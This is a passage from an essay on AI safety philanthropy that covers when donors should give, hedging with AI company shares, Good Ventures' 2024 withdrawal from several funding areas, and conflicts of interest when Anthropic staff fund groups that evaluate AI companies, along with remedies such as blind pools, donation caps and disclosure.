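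Health charities can spend large sums by expanding what they already do. In August, Coefficient Giving put $212 million towards a $276 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. AI safety has few programmes that can expand this way. Coefficient Giving doubts that even global health will have enough fundable plans and leaders, and it is offering to seed new funds, each with a manager responsible for one problem.

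### Reasons to wait

A donor who waits can invest the money in the meantime and may learn where to give it. By late 2027, for instance, it should be clearer which AI safety groups used their large 2026 grants well. The donor may also lose interest. These effects combine into one figure:

*Advantage of waiting = (1 + r)ᵗ × k × p*

- r is the yearly investment return, after inflation, and t is the number of years.
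- k is how much better the donor's choice will be (1.2 means 20% better).
- p is the chance that the donor still gives the money.

Suppose a donor earns 7% a year for three years, makes 20% better choices at the end, and has a 5% chance each year of dropping the plan. Waiting multiplies the good done by 1.26 (1.225 × 1.2 × 0.857). In the middle forecast, giving now has an advantage of 1.5 if value halves with each doubling, so the donor should give now. If value falls by only 30%, the advantage is 1.2 and waiting is slightly better. Under both assumptions, giving now is better in the high forecast and waiting is better in the low forecast.

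The calculation assumes that the money will still be useful in three years. Many AI safety donors think that transformative AI could arrive within that time, and research funded afterwards may then come too late. That possibility, and the time organisations need to grow, make giving now the better choice for a donor who already knows of a good project. A donor who doesn't know of one can reasonably wait for better information, ideally with a deadline for deciding.

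### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Mission hedging gives some donors a reason to keep shares in AI companies. It means investing in assets that rise in value when the problem the donor cares about gets worse. If AI advances unexpectedly fast, AI shares will probably rise sharply just as safety work becomes most urgent, so the donor will have the most money when it is most useful.

In an invented example, a donor with $1 million thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. A dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if progress is fast and 1 unit if it is slow. Two possible investments are each worth $1.2 million on average.

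| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index fund | $1.2 million, 3.6 million units | $1.2 million, 1.2 million units | 2.4 million units |
| AI shares | $2 million, 6 million units | $400,000, 400,000 units | 3.2 million units |

The AI shares do a third more good without earning a higher average return. But this is true only if a dollar does more good when progress is fast, which is doubtful now that so many of the field's donors own AI shares. If those shares rise sharply, Anthropic's staff, the OpenAI Foundation and Good Ventures will all have more to give at once, and organisations may be unable to hire quickly enough to spend the money. If a dollar did only half a unit of good in that case, the AI shares would produce 700,000 units on average and the index fund 900,000. The donor would then do better with investments that hold their value when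 AI shares crash and other donors have to cut back.

A single company's shares are a worse hedge, because AI can advance quickly while that company falls behind. Suppose a competitor overtakes the company in half of the cases where progress is fast, leaving the donor with $400,000 in those cases too. With the original values per dollar, the shares would produce an average of 2 million units, less than the index fund.

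Anthropic's employees are especially exposed to this risk because their salaries and unvested shares depend on the same company. Once the lockup ends, someone who believes in mission hedging could spread the money across several AI companies and chipmakers. Someone who has promised to cover a small group's salaries for the next year should sell enough shares to do so as soon as possible, because the group can't rely on shares that might halve in value to pay its staff.

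## How donors affect what AI safety organisations do

A large gift gives the donor some influence over the group that accepts it, even if the donor never asks for anything. Donors decide which groups have enough money to operate. Groups may plan their work around what they think donors like, hire people the donors already know, and avoid criticising a donor they depend on. Any of these effects would leave the field broadly agreeing with its funders, so agreement alone doesn't show how the money has affected it.

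### The areas Good Ventures stopped funding

Funders publish their grants but rarely their refusals, so outsiders can't compare the projects a funder chose with equally good ones it turned down. That comparison would be the best way to separate a donor's preferences from the quality of the proposals. The next best evidence comes from a funder leaving a whole area without having learned anything bad about the work, as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, did in June 2024.

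Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that it had expanded into more areas than its leaders had time and energy for. It also wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities. The foundation made the decision itself rather than leaving it to the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who recommend its grants.

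The announcement didn't name the areas. Readers pieced together a partial list in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared the news. The list included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, research on whether digital minds matter morally, and projects linked to the rationality community around LessWrong.

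Moskovitz answered questions there at length, and said that fear of bad publicity, which many readers saw as the reason for the decision, was too narrow an explanation. He said each funding area also took up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He had long deferred to Open Philanthropy's staff and had disliked too many of the results. He no longer wanted to find out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed.

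Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, thought the new policy was closer to a "blacklist" than a shorter list of priorities. AI safety was still a priority for Good Ventures and Lightcone worked on it, yet Lightcone could no longer get a grant. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to use broad criteria for the cuts. He accepted that this would leave some valuable work without his money.

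A cut of less than 5% of a large foundation's spending can remove most of a small field's budget. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum thread from a few months later, a contributor from Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months through animal areas that Good Ventures was now leaving. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also raised some money for research on digital sentience, but no long-term commitments. Lightcone survived too, and Moskovitz later helped fund Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons.

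In the same thread, people argued about whether Open Philanthropy would still fund conservative groups, after Habryka claimed that it wouldn't fund anyone even close to the right of centre. Someone replied "This is false" and gave no evidence. Habryka answered that he had talked to several people at or close to Open Philanthropy, who seemed to agree that it was very hesitant about anything "right-coded". Others pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration, and to the American Conservative Union, for work on criminal justice. None of these grants was for AI policy, and the second dated from 2021, so they are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy would fund in that field after the change. Coefficient Giving largely settled the point in October 2025, when it cited conservative AI policy groups as an example of good projects that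 may not suit Good Ventures.

By then Good Ventures had partly changed its mind. On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that it would again consider research on digital minds and would look at a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. The next day Coefficient Giving published its call for more AI safety funders, asking them to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Researchers on digital minds had been without their field's main source of money for about sixteen months because of how two donors felt about the subject. This is strong evidence that a dominant donor's preferences affect which work goes ahead. It doesn't show that the preferences were wrong, since Moskovitz openly hoped that other people would fund what he had dropped.

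Donors' choices don't explain every gap in AI safety work. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient Giving post, claims that most of the useful activities in AI safety have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI developers from theft and sabotage. This is plausible, but the number of applications partly depends on what people think the funder wants, since few people will spend a month on a proposal they expect the only large funder to reject.

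Coefficient Giving now tries to fill such gaps by helping to start organisations itself. A founder whose idea came from a grantmaker is likely to share that grantmaker's view of the problem. According to its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes a grant less likely to be turned down because a colleague finds it strange.

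### Guessing what a funder wants

Researchers could test whether groups shape their plans around a funder by asking the groups in confidence which projects they dropped before applying. They could also compare proposals from before and after a funder announced new priorities. Nobody seems to have done either, so the evidence is mostly testimony.

Habryka's account is the most detailed. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, both partly meant to bring in donors other than Good Ventures. He told Moskovitz that Open Philanthropy's staff had repeatedly discouraged this work, sometimes explicitly and sometimes in passing remarks. He said he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He also believed the 2024 decision had made people more cautious. Moskovitz trusted his account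 and conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". Moskovitz said he hadn't intended this and promised to reduce it if he could.

Moskovitz's concession is unusual, but it isn't independent evidence, because he was relying on Habryka's impression of other people's feelings. Habryka also had a stake in the argument because he had just lost a funder.

Secrecy probably makes the problem worse. Moskovitz said he avoided explaining particular decisions because each explanation gave critics something more to attack. That is understandable, but a group that doesn't know what a donor will tolerate has to guess, and the safest course is to avoid anything the donor might object to. In the thread about lost funding, someone from Manifund speculated that Open Philanthropy had never supported it partly because of the speakers at Manifest, a related conference. If that guess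 is wrong, Manifund could drop a controversial speaker without improving its chances of a grant.

### Shared networks

Donors can also influence who works in a field. A grantee may recruit from the courses, conferences and online forums that its funder supports, and end up with staff who already see the problem as the funder does. The best test would be whether people in these networks get jobs more often than equally qualified outsiders. The existing evidence is a long list of connections and doesn't include this comparison.

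Some funders, AI companies and safety organisations are closely connected. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, which says that 80% of the people it trains go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. It also funds BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people, including staff at the UK's AI institute and at major AI companies. AI companies and the bodies that check them therefore both employ people who trained on courses funded by Coefficient Giving. Transformer reported that three of the nearly 30 Anthropic employees who registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026 were recruiters.

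This could happen without favouritism. Until recently few people outside these circles worked on catastrophic risks from AI, so an employer looking for experience had few other candidates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that the researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and argues that they escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people with different training and funding.

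### What academic studies have found

Two academic studies examine how effective altruist money and ideas shaped the field. The broader history is a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They write that the first organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw controlling very advanced AI as an extremely hard technical problem and expected AI's abilities to jump suddenly. From about 2015, influence moved to a less pessimistic group, including Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected gradual progress and wanted to work closely with AI companies.

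Karnofsky was also building Open Philanthropy's AI programme, which had granted about $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff think it hard to overstate the effect of this money, which let the funder "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They say a funder's opinions matter so much in this field because nobody can measure whether a catastrophe has become less likely, so funders have to rely on their beliefs about strategy. An environmental charity, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide or water quality.

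One disputed example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development of dangerous technology. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The two sides can't settle this by looking at results, because they disagree about what would have happened without the grant.

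The same difficulty applies to the history as a whole. The more optimistic group gained influence as money arrived, but AI companies were also becoming more powerful, and only they could afford the computers and salaries needed for the most advanced work. Researchers who wanted to study the best models would probably have moved closer to the companies anyway. Open Philanthropy also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it did not fund only organisations that shared its views.

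In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They argue that several overlapping movements, including effective altruism, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this through online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

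According to the study, grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened the community and extended its influence over how outsiders think about AI. The fund lasted less than a year, but the researchers found the community "still going strong" afterwards. This suggests that money can spread ideas quickly, and that the ideas don't need the same donor to survive. The study describes how the community works and wasn't designed to measure what the community would have believed with different funders.

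### The dispute over money from AI companies' staff

Donations from AI companies' staff raise a more specific worry, because many recipients study, rate or campaign against the donors' employers. Critics expect these donors to fund technical research and evaluations of what AI models can do, and to avoid groups that want to pause AI development or regulate it heavily. One forum critic quoted by Transformer predicted that the donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and warned that recipients could come to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

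In spring 2026, another forum commenter explained the worry in more detail. They expected Anthropic's donors to assume that people can learn to control superintelligent AI, that building more advanced models helps them do so, and that technical research reduces the danger more than activism and treaties do. If those assumptions are wrong, the commenter argued, the research could even do harm by reassuring legislators while the companies race ahead. The person replying agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work, but thought such research was worth funding even if it might fail. They wanted other donors to compensate by funding advocacy.

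Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz and Tuna, its main funders, did hold a stake in Anthropic until 2025, but the refusal is weak evidence that this was the motive. A funder with no stake might also refuse because it thought PauseAI's campaigns don't work, as some people in the field do.

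The worry is greatest for organisations that review AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends that leading companies have independent bodies do such reviews, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, described his colleagues as a possible major source of donations to the nonprofits that would do these reviews. He wrote that many of these nonprofits are "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

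A reviewer might own no Anthropic shares and still depend on people who do. Suppose a group has a yearly budget of $1 million, of which $800,000 comes from the staff of one company. If the group's director thinks a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending those gifts, publishing it has an expected cost of $80,000. If the company's staff gave only $200,000, the expected cost would be $20,000. This can affect what the group publishes even if nobody threatens the director.

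Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that AI companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure "unless there’s accountability mechanisms for the whole industry". He still welcomes donations from staff who know the industry. Someone who trains models may recognise a useless safety test faster than a professional grantmaker. Such knowledge helps most with technical work, where the critics already expect most of the money to go.

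Defenders add that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another. Some have donated to candidates who want to regulate AI, but one of those they have supported most, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which Anthropic itself backed. Donations to a campaign to halt Anthropic's research would be better evidence that employees are independent of the company.

Staff donations could also make the field less dependent on a single funder, but only if the donors don't all take the same advice. In the 2024 forum discussion, one commenter largely regretted having discouraged people from earning to give, and thought the movement's leaders had relied far too heavily on two big funders, one of which was FTX. Coefficient Giving is likely to supply about 54% of philanthropic AI safety money in 2026. If Anthropic's employees added $840 million a year, as in the middle forecast, and chose the recipients themselves,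 Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 37%. If they gave it all through Coefficient Giving, that share would rise to 68%.

#### Evidence since the listing

Open criticism of Anthropic has increased even as donations from its staff have drawn nearer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that some prominent safety figures broke with the company in the months before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety, which could have hoped for donations from Anthropic's staff, organised the November statement against the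 company.

This counts against the claim that the prospect of donations has silenced the field. Some people may still have kept quiet, since there would be no record of it, and those who speak out may be the ones with the least to lose. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures, one commenter was unwilling to describe what Open Philanthropy had told its staff except from an anonymous account.

Many employees still can't donate most of their shares, as Pollard reported, so there are no grant figures from after the listing to test either side's predictions. There are only hints about what the donors intend. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, cites a New York Times writer who spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they discussed the listing, they most often talked about where to donate the stock. He also cites a report that some plan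 to support organisations linked to effective altruism. Shultz, who dislikes the movement, objects that its rich members think they know better than everyone else where their money should go, which may be true but would also apply to most large donors.

From mid-2027, researchers could compare watchdogs that accept money from Anthropic's staff with similar ones that refuse it. If the first group became gentler towards Anthropic after the gifts arrived, but not towards OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that would be good evidence for the critics' view. A simple count of grants would be less useful, because technical research costs more than campaigning and so could receive most of the money even from unbiased donors.

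### What recipients' rules allow

In March 2026 Transformer asked which groups accept money connected to AI companies, and found that their rules vary a great deal.

| Organisation | What it does | Rule in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluates AI models and companies' safety measures | Takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
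| Epoch AI | Publishes data on AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer | Takes nothing from frontier AI companies or, at present, from their employees |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research, and in some cases advocacy | No published policy on gifts from frontier companies' staff |

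METR's written rule would still allow donations from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR. METR told Transformer that it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect "our actual and perceived impartiality". But METR could relax this practice more easily than a published rule, especially when money is short.

Tarbell's rule is the strictest of these, but it covers employees and not investors. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors once held a stake in Anthropic. Transformer discloses the funding in its article on Anthropic's donors, so readers can take it into account.

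The lack of a published policy matters more for some groups than for others. FAR.AI tests companies' models, so readers have good reason to ask who pays for the tests. It matters less for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the attempt to build superintelligent AI and which Transformer lists among the groups least likely to receive much Anthropic money. Epoch AI's openness to company money is less worrying than it sounds, because its $68 million from Coefficient Giving means it could afford to lose a company's support.

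### Possible remedies

An AI evaluator with a yearly budget of $5 million might receive $2 million of it as Anthropic shares from 40 employees. If it keeps the shares and then publishes a finding that lowers their price by 10%, it loses $200,000. Selling the shares on arrival removes that conflict of interest at almost no cost. The evaluator can easily promise to do this, and a donor-advised fund will often have sold the shares before making the grant. But the evaluator still gets 40% of its budget from people who would prefer the share price to rise, and it may want them to give again next year.

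Limits on donations deal with this dependence if they apply to the combined gifts of a company's staff. A limit of 5% per donor would change nothing, because each of the 40 employees gives $50,000, or 1% of the budget. A limit of 10% for all the staff of one company would cut their combined gifts from $2 million to $500,000, and the evaluator would have to raise the other $1.5 million elsewhere. Small groups without a large foundation behind them may be unable to replace the lost money.

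In a blind pool, donors give to a fund that hides their names from the recipients and, ideally, hides the recipients from them. A donor who works at an AI company then can't punish a group for a critical report, and the group can't court particular donors. But if recipients know that most of the money comes from people at Anthropic, they can still guess what the donors would dislike. A pool with donors from several competing companies would work better, since a report that hurts one company may help another. The pool's manager chooses the grants, and so gains the influence that the donors give up.

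Donors may not like the arrangement either. When a commenter suggested in 2024 that Good Ventures endow an independent regranter, Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to think critics would then hold the regranter responsible instead of him. As an example, he said he had funded a group for unrelated work, and when it later backed Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney, many residents resented him for supporting Boudin. Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect a donor's reputation but thought it would still make the field's funding more diverse, because the donor could no longer take the money back. Multi-year grants give recipients some of the same security without requiring the donor to give up all control over the money.

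Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to combine with the others. US charities don't have to publish their donors' names, and a gift from a donor-advised fund may arrive in the name of the fund's sponsor. A group would therefore have to ask its donors where they work. It could then publish the share of its income that comes from each AI company's staff without naming anyone. This would help readers judge the group's reports, but it wouldn't reduce what a critical report costs the group.

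The right combination depends on what the recipient does. An organisation that certifies a company's safety claims should take nothing from that company's staff, because its verdict is of little use if people doubt it. A training course or theoretical research group can reasonably accept the money if it limits the amount and discloses it. Anthropic's donors could still help evaluators indirectly by paying for technical research that Coefficient Giving now supports, so that Coefficient Giving could spend some of that money on evaluators instead. The evaluators would then depend more on Coefficient Giving, so they would still need other donors with no connection to the companies they judge, including people who earn to give in other industries.
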